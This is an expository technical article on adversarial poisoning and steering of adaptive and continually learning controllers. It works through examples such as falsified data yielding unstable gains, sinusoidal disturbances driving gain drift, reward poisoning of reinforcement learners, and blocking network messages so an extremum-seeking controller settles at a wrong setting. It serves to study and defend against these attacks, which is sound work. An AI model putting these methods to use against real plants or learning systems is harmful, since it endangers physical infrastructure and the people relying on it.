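# How adversaries can steer self-tuning and continually learning controllers

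## How a controller learns while it runs, and where an adversary can interfere

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while it runs, using data it collects along the way. Engineers use adaptive controllers when a process ages, when its surroundings change, or when nobody has an accurate model of it. Aircraft autopilots drove much of the early work. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts that high-performance aircraft in the 1950s met too wide a range of flight conditions for a controller with constant settings. The data an adaptive controller collects determine how its parameters change, so anyone who can alter those data can influence the controller, and in some cases choose its behaviour. Poisoning means altering the data or rewards on which a learner updates, so that the learner itself changes.

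### A heated tank and three ways of adapting

Take a tank of water with an electric heater. Control engineers call the physical process, here the tank, the plant. Once a minute a thermometer reports how far the water is from the desired temperature, and the controller raises or lowers the heater power in response. Let x be the deviation in degrees and u the change in power, in kilowatts above or below the usual level. A simple model of the plant is

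x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

where a is the share of a deviation that remains after a minute, b is the warming that one extra kilowatt produces, and w is a random disturbance. Suppose that a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The controller applies u = −k·x, and the number k is its feedback gain. A rule that maps each situation to an action is a policy, and a feedback gain is a very simple one. With this rule the tank multiplies each deviation by 0.9 − 0.5k every minute. Deviations die out as long as that factor lies between −1 and 1, which means a gain between −0.2 and 3.8. A gain of 1.8 removes a deviation in a single minute, apart from the disturbance. Above 3.8 each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and the swings grow.

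In practice nobody knows a and b exactly. A self-tuning regulator estimates them while it runs and recomputes its gain from the estimates. It usually does this by least squares, which picks the a and b that minimize the sum of squared differences between recorded and predicted deviations. Without noise, two records are enough for the tank. If a deviation of 2 degrees shrank to 1.8 with no change of power, a is 0.9. If one extra kilowatt at zero deviation produced a deviation of half a degree, b is 0.5. The regulator then sets k = a/b = 1.8, treating the estimates as the true values, which control theorists call certainty equivalence.

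If an adversary changes the second record in this example from 0.5 to 0.2, least squares returns b = 0.2 and the gain becomes 4.5. The real tank's b is still 0.5, so every deviation is multiplied by −1.35 at each step and grows. Ordinary noise can do similar harm. In *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019), Matni, Proutiere and colleagues designed certainty-equivalent controllers for a slightly unstable plant with three state variables. Even with data from 100 trajectories, about one controller in ten failed to stabilise it.

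Estimation also needs excitation, which means that the signals must vary in enough ways to determine the parameters. While the gain stays fixed, u is always −k times x, so the records determine only the combination a − b·k, not a and b separately. Designers add small test signals to the input to separate them, because a self-tuning design of this kind can be unstable unless its estimates converge to the true values (*Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, 2025). The test signals also disturb the plant, so they must be large enough for the controller to learn the parameters but small enough to keep control accurate. The control theorist Feldbaum described this tradeoff in 1960 and called the problem dual control.

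Extremum seeking does not use a model of the plant. Suppose the tank has a circulation pump and heats most efficiently at some unknown pump speed. The controller adds a small sine wave to the speed and measures the efficiency. The efficiency rises and falls with the wave when the speed is below the best value, and moves opposite to the wave when the speed is above it. If the speed is s + A·sin(ωt) and the efficiency curve has slope g at s, the measurement contains a term close to g·A·sin(ωt). Multiplying the measurement by (2/A)·sin(ωt) and averaging over a cycle leaves approximately g. The controller raises s if g is positive, lowers it if g is negative, and keeps probing. Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, traces the method to 1922, when the French engineer Maurice LeBlanc proposed it for electric railways. Practitioners used it for decades before Krstic and Wang rigorously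 proved its stability in 2000.

Reinforcement learning works from rewards. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. In a coarse version of the tank, the states are "cold" and "right" and the actions are "heat" and "idle". Heating a cold tank brings it to the right temperature within a minute, idling leaves it cold, and a tank already at the right temperature stays there. Each minute that begins at the right temperature earns a reward of 1, and every other minute earns 0. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 every minute for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10.

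The Q-value of an action in a given state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from then on. Heating a cold tank has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and idling for a minute before heating has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so heating is better. Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values. After each step, it moves the entry for the state and action just tried part of the way towards the sum of the reward received and 0.9 times the highest entry for the next state. It needs no model of the tank, but its purpose is similar to that of the self-tuning regulator. Matni and colleagues observe that both refine an initial policy or model as data come in.

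Researchers often judge a learning controller by its regret, the extra cost it accumulates compared with the best controller for the true plant. If the best controller costs 1 unit a minute and the learning one has spent 1,100 units after 1,000 minutes, the regret is 100. Good algorithms for linear plants keep regret growing roughly as the square root of time, so the extra cost per minute tends to zero. If regret grows in proportion to time, the controller keeps incurring extra cost because of what it has failed to learn. Because regret adds up all shortfalls, it cannot distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones, a difference that matters for physical plants.

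### What an adversary can alter

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each step of the loop into four exchanges and lets an adversary interfere with any of them. The environment enters a state, the learner receives an observation, the environment receives an action, and the learner receives a reward. If a controller keeps records and communicates over a network, an adversary can also interfere with the stored records and the delivery of messages. The table lists the five channels that matter most for adaptive controllers.

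| Channel | What the adversary alters | What stays honest |
|---|---|---|
| Live sensor readings | The measurement on its way to the controller | The plant, and the commands that reach it |
| Stored data | Past records from which the controller learns | The current reading, and the plant |
| Reward signal | The number that rates each step | The readings, the actions and the plant's response to them |
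| The environment itself | The plant's state, or the way it responds to actions | The readings and rewards, which correctly describe the changed plant |
| Message delivery | Whether a message arrives | The content of every message that does arrive |

Interference with one channel soon affects others. If a thermometer reads 5 degrees too low, the controller overheats the water, so the true temperature becomes wrong as well. An adversary who replaces the controller's action before it reaches the plant causes a different error, because the learner pairs the outcome with an action the plant never received.

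In *Regret Bounds for LQ Adaptive Control Under Database Attacks*, Chekan and Langbort (2020) assume that an adversary tampers with stored data but not with live readings. They defend this assumption on practical grounds. A designer uses a separate database because the controller has little memory of its own, so the controller can compare a new entry with the reading it has just received but cannot check old entries later.

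Checking for false data does not reveal environment attacks, because the data are accurate. Some of these attacks push the plant into a different state. Others, which *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists under environment poisoning, change the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Blocking messages requires the least access. *Resilient Extremum Seeking Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Denial-of-Service Attacks* (Teixeira, Coutinho and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks of this kind, in which the adversary falsifies nothing. The effect depends heavily on whether the receiver replaces a missing value with zero or with the last value that arrived.

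An adversary also has to avoid notice. McMahan and colleagues model this with a set of permitted alterations that can depend on the true value, so that, for example, a false camera image must resemble the real one.

### Deceiving a controller, corrupting its design and steering it

False readings can fool a controller whose policy never changes. If someone feeds the tank's fixed controller falsely low temperature readings, it overheats the water for as long as they continue. The harm may be serious or permanent, but the policy stays intact. When accurate readings return, the gain is still 1.8 and the controller brings the temperature back down.

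If an adversary poisons a data set before anyone designs the controller, the effect lasts without further action. An engineer who computes a gain from the falsified record above installs a gain of 4.5. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) shows how to alter data so that they still form a trajectory consistent with the plant's behaviour, which makes the changes hard to spot. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) show more generally that the data set alone is not enough to detect the poisoning.

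Steering targets a controller that keeps updating while it runs. The adversary alters some data, which changes the controller and therefore the plant's behavior, and can take these changes into account before altering more data. The usual division of machine-learning attacks into training-time and test-time attacks fits this situation badly, because the controller trains for as long as it runs. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* about "ever-learning agents", whose policy is itself exposed to attack.

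Chekan and Langbort describe two opposing intuitions about whether a controller that keeps learning is easier or harder to corrupt than one designed once from bad data. One is that the loop should amplify the damage, because false data produce a wrong model, the wrong model produces wrong commands, and the commands drive the plant further from where it should be. The other is that the controller keeps receiving new measurements, which should correct for an attack that is limited in extent and duration.

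The tank example supports both. After the poisoned record, the gain is 4.5 and a deviation of 1 degree is amplified to −1.35 a minute later. The large input also makes that minute's record very informative. If the adversary leaves this record unaltered and the regulator repeats its least-squares fit on all three records, the estimate of b rises from 0.2 to about 0.48 and the gain falls to about 1.83, close to the correct value. If the adversary also changes the newly recorded deviation from −1.35 to 0, the record agrees perfectly with the false model and the gain stays at 4.5.

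Fresh measurements therefore help only to the extent that they reach the learner unaltered. The defence proposed by Shinohara and colleagues relies on this. Their controller starts from a protected part of the old data, waits until its own operation has produced enough excitation, and then uses online measurements to reconstruct the part it could not trust. If the adversary can keep interfering, a toy calculation cannot show which intuition is right, and the answer may differ between kinds of controller.

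### The learner as a system under the adversary's control

*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) proposes treating the learner as a plant and the adversary as its controller. Poisoning a fixed data set is then a one-step control problem, because the adversary acts once and the learner trains once. If the learner updates continually, the adversary instead applies a sequence of inputs, and the learner's state changes in response to each.

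Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked this out for data that arrive one item at a time. The learner holds parameters θ and updates them by a fixed rule,

θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), z(t))

where z(t) is the newest item. The adversary sees z(t) and passes on a substitute, z′(t). Each step costs the adversary λ·N(θ) + P(z, z′). The term N measures how far the learner is from what the adversary wants, P measures the size of the alteration, and λ sets the balance between them. The adversary tries to minimise the discounted sum of these costs. This is a Markov decision process in its own right: its state is the pair (θ, z), its action is z′, and the victim's learning rule supplies the dynamics. The sum of the P terms is an attack cost in the sense of the total size of the alterations.

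The choice of N depends on the adversary's aim. An adversary who wants to do damage rewards distance from a good model, while one with a target penalises distance from a particular model. For a controller, the counterpart of the target model is a target policy, the policy that the adversary wants the controller to adopt. Forcing a chosen policy is the stronger aim, because an adversary who can impose any policy can also impose a harmful one, but an adversary who can do damage can't necessarily impose a chosen policy. Any gain above 3.8 or below −0.2 destabilises the tank, whereas to impose a gain of exactly 0.6, the adversary must bring the estimates to a particular ratio and hold them there while honest data pull them back.

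A target policy may also look harmless. At a gain of 0.6, the tank is stable but recovers slowly, which an operator could easily blame on wear. Zhu notes that the adversary's goal may not be the exact opposite of the learner's, so operators can't rely on a sharp fall in performance to reveal an attack.

The adversary's knowledge matters as much as its aim. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the adversary knows the learning algorithm and has access to the policy's internal parameters. A black-box adversary knows less and must rely on observations or queries. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard mostly assume a white-box adversary who knows f, the starting parameters and all past data, but not the future data or the distribution that generates it. A learner proven to withstand a white-box adversary also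 withstands adversaries who know less but can make the same alterations. However, an attack that succeeds with white-box knowledge may not be possible for an adversary who knows less.

An adversary who planned ahead did almost as well without knowing the future data as with it. In one experiment, the learner estimated the centres of two clusters of numbers. The true centres were −1 and +1, the learner started from −2 and +2, and the adversary wanted −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the adversary's total cost was 3,643 with no interference and 3,372 for a greedy adversary, who considered only the current step. An adversary who planned 100 steps ahead, carried out the first step and then planned again reduced the cost to 1,265. Complete knowledge of the future data would have reduced it to 1,256. A black-box variant, which learned its attack by reinforcement learning without a formula for f, reached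 1,267. The planning adversary altered the data heavily at the start to move the learner quickly, then needed only small alterations to keep it near the target.

Greedy attacks performed better in later work. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) studies an adversary who alters the labels in a data stream, and finds that a greedy attack is nearly optimal if it accounts for the learner's next update and tunes the weight on that update beforehand. In a simple linear classifier trained on very large batches, accuracy collapses abruptly once the attack passes a critical strength. Mixing clean examples into each batch weakens the attack, which suggests that fresh data helps correct the learner.

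However, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard draw each data item from a fixed distribution that the learner does not affect, and the 2023 analysis uses the same setup. By contrast, a controller's commands affect its next measurements, so poisoning its data also changes the genuine measurements it later receives. The framework can account for this if the adversary's state also includes the plant's state, but results for classifiers and clustering may not hold for physical systems such as tanks and motors.

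Seeing the learner as a plant also suggests a defence, and Zhu proposes limiting how much control the adversary has over the learner. If the tank's regulator never accepts an estimate of b below 0.3 and its estimate of a stays at 0.9, its gain stays at or below 3. The poisoned record can then make the control worse but cannot make the tank unstable.

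## Small disturbances that drove 1980s adaptive controllers unstable

In the early 1980s, control theorists found that small, ordinary disturbances could make adaptive controllers unstable. Nobody had chosen these disturbances to do harm. A constant offset in a measurement or a faint hum from the electricity supply was enough, because either could slowly change the controller's gains. Most of these controllers used model-reference adaptive control. Unlike the tank's self-tuning regulator, this method adjusts the gains directly, without first estimating a model of the plant.

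### How model-reference adaptive control adjusts its gains

The designer starts with a reference model, a simple formula for how the plant ought to respond to a command r. While the plant runs, the controller computes the model's output, y_m, for the same command and subtracts it from the measured output, y. The difference, e = y − y_m, is the tracking error. For a plant with one state variable, the controller applies

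u = k_r·r + k_y·y

and changes both gains continuously:

rate of change of k_r = −γ·e·r

rate of change of k_y = −γ·e·y

The positive number γ sets the speed of adaptation, and the minus signs are correct for a plant whose output rises with its input. Suppose that r = 2, the model's output is 1 and the plant's output is 1.5. The plant has responded too strongly, and the error is 0.5. If γ = 1, the law lowers k_r at a rate of 1 per second and k_y at a rate of 0.75 per second, and both changes reduce the input. k_r changes faster because it multiplies the larger signal. The gains stop changing when the error is zero.

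By 1980 theorists had proved that several adaptive control schemes keep every signal bounded and bring the tracking error to zero. The proofs assumed that there were no disturbances and that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of lags between its input and output.

### A gain that can only grow

If the command is zero, the model's output is zero too, so e = y and k_y changes at the rate −γ·y². A square is never negative, so k_y can only fall. Writing k for −k_y and setting γ = 1 gives a controller that French, Ilchmann and Ryan (2005), in *Robustness in the graph topology of a common adaptive controller*, describe as the basis of many adaptive designs:

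u = −k·y, rate of change of k = y²

In one example, a plant's output y changes at the rate a·y + u, where u is the control input. If a is positive, the output grows without bound when there is no control. The controller, which can only raise its gain k, does so until k exceeds a. The output then decays to zero, and k settles at a finite value.

With a constant disturbance d added, the output changes at the rate a·y + u + d. Once k exceeds a, the output settles near d/(k − a) instead of zero, and k keeps rising at the rate d²/(k − a)². Therefore (k − a)³ grows as 3d²t, and the gain rises without limit, though more and more slowly. Control theorists call this parameter drift. With d = 0.1, the gain is about 3 above a after 15 minutes, 6 above after two hours and 30 above after ten days. Halving the disturbance makes each stage take four times as long. Meanwhile the output shrinks from 0.033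 to 0.017 to 0.003 at those three times, so anyone who watches only the output will think that control is improving.

French and colleagues prove that the gain still settles if the disturbance has finite energy, meaning its square adds to a finite total over all time. A short disturbance can therefore raise the gain only by a finite amount, though the increase is permanent. The guarantee does not cover persistent disturbances.

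If the plant were exactly first-order, the drift would not make it unstable, because any gain above *a* stabilises it. But real sensors, heaters and motors add small lags that the designer's model leaves out. Engineers call these lags unmodelled dynamics, and with them a high enough gain makes the plant oscillate.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated this combination of drift and hidden lags. They wrote their plant as a transfer function, in which s stands for differentiation with respect to time:

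2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The first factor is the part of the plant the designer knows about, and its output changes at the rate −y + 2u. The second factor is the unmodelled part, a fast, heavily damped response that leaves slow signals almost unchanged. The reference model was 3/(s + 3). Without the second factor, gains of k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 would match this model exactly. The simulations started from k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, which gave a stable loop, and used an adaptation speed of 1.

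The second factor limits how far k_y can safely go. A standard stability test on this plant shows that, with fixed gains, the loop is stable only while k_y stays above about −17. At that limit it oscillates at about 16.1 radians per second. Rohrs and colleagues ran the adaptive controller with these commands and disturbances:

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
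| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output appears to settle, k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | Output settles with an error, k_y drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction arrives with the wrong sign and strengthens the oscillation it should reduce. At 8 radians per second, the lag is smaller and the instability comes from gain drift alone. The tracking error and the measured output contain the same oscillation, so their product contains its square, which does not average to zero. The gain k_y falls while k_r rises, each at a rate of about half the average of that square, and the average output stays almost correct.

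The run with a zero command and a constant disturbance behaves almost exactly like the first-order example, because the error equals the measured output. The same calculation for this plant shows that k_y takes about 800 seconds to drift from −0.65 to −17.

Making the disturbance smaller only delayed the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. When they replaced the hidden factor with a less damped one, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), a disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t made the system unstable in about the same time as the larger disturbance had with the original factor. With a constant command, none of the systems they analysed withstood a sinusoidal disturbance at any frequency they tried. Filtering the output or the error did not prevent the instability, and discrete-time schemes, including a self-tuning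 regulator, gave similar results.

Rohrs (1982) had already argued in a doctoral thesis that all existing adaptive algorithms shared the weakness. Each contained what Rohrs called an infinite-gain operator. The adaptation law multiplies two signals and integrates the product, so a bounded error can produce a change in the gains that grows as long as the error lasts.

The control theorist Karl Johan Åström, in a comment printed after the 1985 paper, agreed that the failures were real but thought that infinite gain did not fully explain them. A constant command cannot determine two gains, because many pairs of gains produce the same steady output. A disturbance can push the controller along the curve of these equally good pairs until it reaches an unstable one. A sinusoidal command determines both gains, and the problem disappears if its frequency is low enough and its amplitude large enough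 to outweigh the disturbance. For cases where the designer cannot choose the command, Åström's advice, which he summed up as the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data," was to monitor excitation and, when it is poor, either add test signals or switch adaptation off.

Rohrs and colleagues warned that, even with sufficient excitation, an adaptive system may tolerate only extremely small disturbances. The frequency of the excitation also matters. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, proved that gains can drift even with exciting signals and arbitrarily slow adaptation. For a single gain, their criterion multiplies the signal's energy at each frequency by the real part of the loop's response there, then sums the products. Slow adaptation is stable if the sum is positive and unstable if it is negative. The harmful frequencies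 are those where the real part is negative, which means the response lags by between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle.

### A disturbance that changes only now and then

A disturbance that stays constant except for occasional switches in value can cause drift. Riedle, Cyr and Kokotovic (1984), in *Disturbance instabilities in an adaptive system*, derived an equation for this drift and showed that infrequent switches, if they continue, push stable equilibria to infinity.

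The controller described above shows how this can happen. Suppose the command is constant and a constant disturbance acts on the plant's input. The gains adjust until the output is correct and then stop, with the sum k_r + k_y at the value that cancels the disturbance. When the disturbance switches to another value, the output is wrong for a while and the gains move to a new equilibrium. When it switches back, the sum of the gains returns to its old value, but the individual gains do not. Over the two switches, k_y falls and k_r rises, each by γ/2 times the squared error added up over both transients. The next pair of switches moves them further in the same direction.

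Between switches the tracking error is zero and the gains are constant, so an observer would have to compare the gains over several switches to notice the drift.

*Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (Ioannou and Kokotovic, 1984) identified parameter drift as one of five instability mechanisms. Engineers responded with dead zones, leakage and projection, which all restrict adaptation. *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (Karafyllis and Krstic, 2025) observes that none of the earlier remedies could both prevent drift and keep the plant within a chosen small error when the sizes of the disturbance and the parameters were unknown. It presents a design that does both for one class of plants.

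### Quiet operation followed by a burst

Drift does not always end in permanent instability. Sometimes the output stays calm for a long time, erupts briefly and becomes calm again, a pattern known as bursting. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a very simple example. The plant follows

y(t+1) = 1.5·y(t) + a + u(t)

where a is a constant that the controller's model leaves out. The controller assumes that y(t+1) = θ·y(t) + u(t), estimates θ from its prediction errors, and chooses u so that the output should be 1. The output can then stay at exactly 1 while θ is wrong by a. If a = 0.9, the estimate settles at 2.4 instead of 1.5. With θ at 2.4, the loop multiplies any deviation by −0.9 at each step, so deviations die out, but only just.

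With the adaptation settings in Åström's example, the equilibrium becomes unstable when the offset a exceeds about 0.95. Deviations then grow into a burst of large outputs. The offset matters relatively little at that size, so the estimator gets better information about the true coefficient and θ moves back towards 1.5. The output then settles, and the drift can start again.

In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (2010), Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues produced a burst in the control system of a small unmanned aircraft. They added a model-reference adaptive controller to a commercial autopilot and inserted an artificial lag much less benign than the one Rohrs and colleagues had used. In tests that connected the flight hardware to a simulated aircraft, the controller followed slow sinusoidal turn commands at 0.1 and 0.5 radians per second. At 1 radian per second, it burst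 for about 20 seconds and commanded turn rates of up to 100 degrees per second in either direction. They judged that the aircraft would probably have been lost without the autopilot's built-in limits on the commands it passed on.

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that a wide class of estimators is open to bursting. The measurement is y = w·θ* + d, where w is a list of known signals, θ* is the list of true parameters and d is a disturbance no larger than δ. The estimator must keep its estimates in a permitted set that contains θ*. It must also find the correct parameters whenever the signals are exciting and the data fit some set of parameters perfectly. Designers would normally want both properties. For any such estimator there are signals and disturbances for which the largest prediction error that keeps recurring, however long the estimator runs, is

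W·D + δ

Here W is the largest size of the signals and D is the distance from θ* to the farthest point of the permitted set. Suppose the true parameters are 1 and −1, and the estimator may choose a value between 0.3 and 3 for the first and between −4 and 4 for the second. Then D is about 5.4, and with signals of size 1, the worst error is about 5.4 whether the disturbance is limited to 0.01 or 0.001.

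The proof constructs the burst in two stages. In the first, for any false parameters θ₀, the signals are varied but so small that the predictions from θ₀ and θ* differ by less than δ. The disturbance is set equal to that difference, so the data fit θ₀ perfectly and the estimator converges to it. In the second stage, the signals increase to full size in the direction where the two predictions differ most. The prediction error jumps, and the sequence can start again.

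Tsakalis also proves a similar result with no disturbance. If the plant's parameters change slowly while its signals are quiet, the estimator receives no information about the change, and the error appears when the signals become active again.

### What carries over to a deliberate attack

A deliberate disturbance affects the controller's equations in the same way as a natural one. In the simulations of Rohrs and colleagues, the disturbance enters the measured output before the controller uses it, as a falsified sensor reading would. An adversary who can add a small persistent oscillation to a sensor can therefore make an unprotected controller of this kind unstable. Limiting the size of the oscillation delays the failure but does not prevent it. An operator has to monitor the gains as well as the tracking error, because the error can stay small or even shrink while the gains drift.

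An adversary who knows the plant can also concentrate a disturbance's energy at frequencies where the criterion of Kokotovic and colleagues is negative, or switch an offset just often enough to keep the gains moving. A natural disturbance may have a frequency that does no harm, or stop before the controller becomes unstable.

But these failures do not impose a target policy. In the examples of Rohrs and colleagues and of Riedle and colleagues, the adaptation law determines the direction of the drift, which ends in instability or continues without limit. A law that can only raise the gain could not lower the tank's gain from 1.8 to the previous section's sluggish target of 0.6. An adversary who wanted a higher gain could stop the disturbance once the gain reached the desired value, but the gain would stay there only if ordinary disturbances did not push it further. Neither paper studies this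 kind of steering.

Tsakalis comes closer, because the construction works for any false parameters in the permitted set. In a simulated example, the plant's output changes at the rate u + d, where u is the control input and d is the disturbance, and the correct feedback gain k_y is −1. For 85 time units the command is small and varied, and the disturbance equals −5y. The plant then behaves like one whose correct gain is 4, and the controller's estimate moves towards 4. When the disturbance stops and the command rises to 1, the controller's feedback has the wrong sign. At a gain of 4, a deviation would grow about 55-fold in each time unit until adaptation brought the gain down again. Whoever sets the disturbance can choose the target gain, because replacing the 5 with another number K moves the target to K − 1.

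This selection works only if the disturbance responds to the plant's output at every moment and the command is small enough for a bounded disturbance to imitate a different plant. In the example, the disturbance could not exceed 0.5, so it could imitate the other plant only while the output stayed below 0.1. An adversary who does not control the command would have to wait until it is small. To hold the false gain afterwards, the adversary must keep matching the disturbance to the difference between the two plants, which grows in proportion to the signals. A small disturbance is therefore enough while the plant is nearly still, but during normal operation the adversary must either keep supplying a larger one or let genuine data correct the gain.

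Excitation helps the defender only if it is large compared with the disturbance. Åström's remedy relies on commands strong enough to outweigh the disturbance. Tsakalis's example uses commands that are just as varied but much weaker, and the controller learns the false gain from them.

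## An optimum-seeking controller misled by blocked messages

An extremum-seeking controller can settle at a wrong setting, unlike a model-reference adaptive controller whose gains drift. Teixeira and colleagues show that an adversary can cause this without falsifying any data, only by blocking selected network messages between the controller and the plant. Attackers blocked commands in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, according to MITRE's *Block Operational Technology Message* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques.

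### How a probe measures a slope

Like the controller that adjusted the pump speed, the one in this case adds a small sinusoidal probe to its setting and multiplies the measured result by the same sinusoid to estimate a slope. Teixeira and colleagues have it minimise a cost with a quadratic curve,

f(θ) = f* + (H/2)·(θ − θ*)²

where θ is the setting, θ* the best setting, f* the cost at that setting and H the curvature. The controller needs only the sign of H, which determines whether the curve has a minimum or a maximum. It keeps a central setting θ̂ and sends the plant the setting θ̂ + a·s. Here a is the amplitude of the probe and s = sin(ωhk), where ω is the frequency, h the time between samples and k the sample number. After each measurement of the cost, y, the controller applies

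θ̂(k+1) = θ̂(k) − h·K·(2/a)·s(k)·y(k)

If the gain K is small, the ups and downs within a cycle mostly cancel, so the repeated updates do the averaging.

To see why the average is the slope, write e for the error θ̂ − θ*. The measured cost is then

y = f* + (H/2)·e² + H·e·a·s + (H/2)·a²·s²

Multiplying by (2/a)·s gives terms in s, s² and s³. Over a full cycle, s and s³ average to zero and s² averages to one half, leaving only H·e, the slope of the curve at θ̂. Each sample therefore multiplies the error by 1 − hKH on average.

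In their simulations, Teixeira and colleagues set θ* = 5, f* = 0, H = 2, a = 0.1 and K = 0.05. They sampled ten times a second and used a probe frequency of 10 radians per second, which gives slightly more than six samples per cycle. With these values, the error shrinks by about 1% per sample and halves in about 7 seconds.

### Blocking one half of each cycle

Now suppose the adversary blocks some commands but lets every measurement through. When a command is missing, the plant's receiver must substitute a value. One common rule is to substitute zero, so the plant runs at a setting of 0 for that sample. The controller still multiplies the resulting cost by the probe's current value, as if the command had arrived.

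An adversary can mislead a controller that has already found the optimum at 5 by blocking commands whenever the probe is positive. The plant then runs at 0, with a cost of 25, while the probe is positive, and just below 5, with a cost of almost 0, while it is negative. Because high costs now coincide with a positive probe, the controller estimates a large positive slope and lowers its setting. It stops only when the cost is the same in both halves of the cycle, which happens when the setting is near 0.

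If the adversary blocks the negative half instead, high costs coincide with a negative probe and the controller raises its setting. The costs in the two halves match again when the setting reaches the other point on the curve with a cost of 25. The curve is symmetric, so this point is at 10, twice the optimum.

The same averaging as before gives the size of the effect. Let σ be 1 when a command arrives and 0 when the adversary blocks it, and let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the averages of σ·s, σ·s² and σ·s³. During blocked samples the cost is f* + (H/2)·θ*², whatever the controller sent. The averaged slope estimate becomes

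(H·c₁/a)·(e² − θ*²) + 2H·c₂·e + H·a·c₃

Without an attack, c₁ and c₃ are zero, c₂ is one half, and the expression reduces to H·e. If blocking is correlated with the probe, c₁ is not zero, so the first term remains, with the amplitude a in its denominator. Blocking the whole positive half of the probe cycle makes c₁ equal to −1/π, or about −0.32. The estimate at the true optimum is then about 159 when it should be zero. Without an attack, an estimate of that size would mean that the setting was wrong by 80.

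Reducing the probe's amplitude a makes the false estimate larger. Designers normally keep a small because the controller converges only to within a distance of the optimum that grows with a. The controller multiplies the measurements by 2/a to compensate for the small variations that a small probe causes. The jump in cost from 0 to 25 does not depend on the probe, so this multiplication magnifies it. Halving a to 0.05 doubles the false estimate to about 318.

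When the first term dominates, the estimate can be zero only if e² is close to θ*², so the setting must be near 0 or 2θ*. The sign of c₁ determines which is stable. With the simulation's values, the stable points from the full equation are 0.08 for positive-half blocking and 9.92 for negative-half blocking. These are averages over a probe cycle, and the setting swings considerably around them, because a single update can move it by as much as 2.5 when the cost is 25.

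Teixeira and colleagues compared three blocking patterns, each of which affected at most half of the samples. They also tested a different rule for missing commands, in which the plant keeps using the last command that arrived:

| Commands blocked | Missing command replaced by zero | Last command held |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary selection | Does not converge to 5 | Converges to 5 |
| While the probe is positive | Goes to about 0 | Converges to 5 |
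| While the probe is negative | Goes to about 10 | Converges to 5 |

Arbitrary blocking can cause the failure even though c₁ should be close to zero if the adversary ignores the probe. Because of the division by a, even a slight chance correlation matters. With half of the commands blocked and c₁ at only −0.01, the stable point of the averaged equation is near 1.9 instead of 5.

In the simulations, an adversary can drive the setting to either of two wrong endpoints by blocking one half of the cycle or the other. Teixeira and colleagues did not test whether weaker correlation could hold the setting at a chosen point in between. The averaged equation allows this, but averaging is reliable only when the setting moves slowly compared with the probe, and here one blocked command can move it by 2.5. The results therefore leave open whether the adversary can impose any target it likes.

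To drive the setting towards 0, the adversary must know when the probe is positive, but does not need to know the curvature or the optimum. Authenticating messages does not help, since every message that arrives is genuine. Once the blocking stops, the slope estimate is correct again and the controller returns to the optimum.

These results assume a single setting and a cost that responds to it immediately. A real plant would delay and smooth the response, which would change when blocking does the most harm. Teixeira and colleagues leave such plants, and controllers that probe several settings at different frequencies, to later work. They report no hardware experiments.

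### Holding the last value

Zero is a reasonable guess for a missing command in ordinary linear feedback, because the correct input itself tends to zero as the plant settles. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared using zero with holding the last input when messages are lost at random, and found that neither rule was always better, even for plants with one state variable. Schenato thought that researchers used zero mainly because it gives simpler equations, and *Resilient Neural-Variable-Structure Consensus Control for Nonlinear MASs with Singular Input Gain* (2025) still describes it as a common assumption in work on resilient control. In extremum seeking, however, zero has no special significance on the cost curve and is usually a poor choice of input.

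If the plant holds the last command instead, it stays close to the current setting during a blocked interval. The cost then differs between blocked and unblocked samples only by an amount proportional to a, which cancels the division by a. Let p be the probe value in the command the plant is using. To a first approximation, the averaged slope estimate is H·e multiplied by twice the average of p·s. Without an attack, p equals s and the multiplier is 1. If the adversary blocks the positive half of each cycle and there are many samples per cycle, the plant holds a command sent when the probe was near zero. The multiplier is then one half, so the controller approaches the optimum at half speed.

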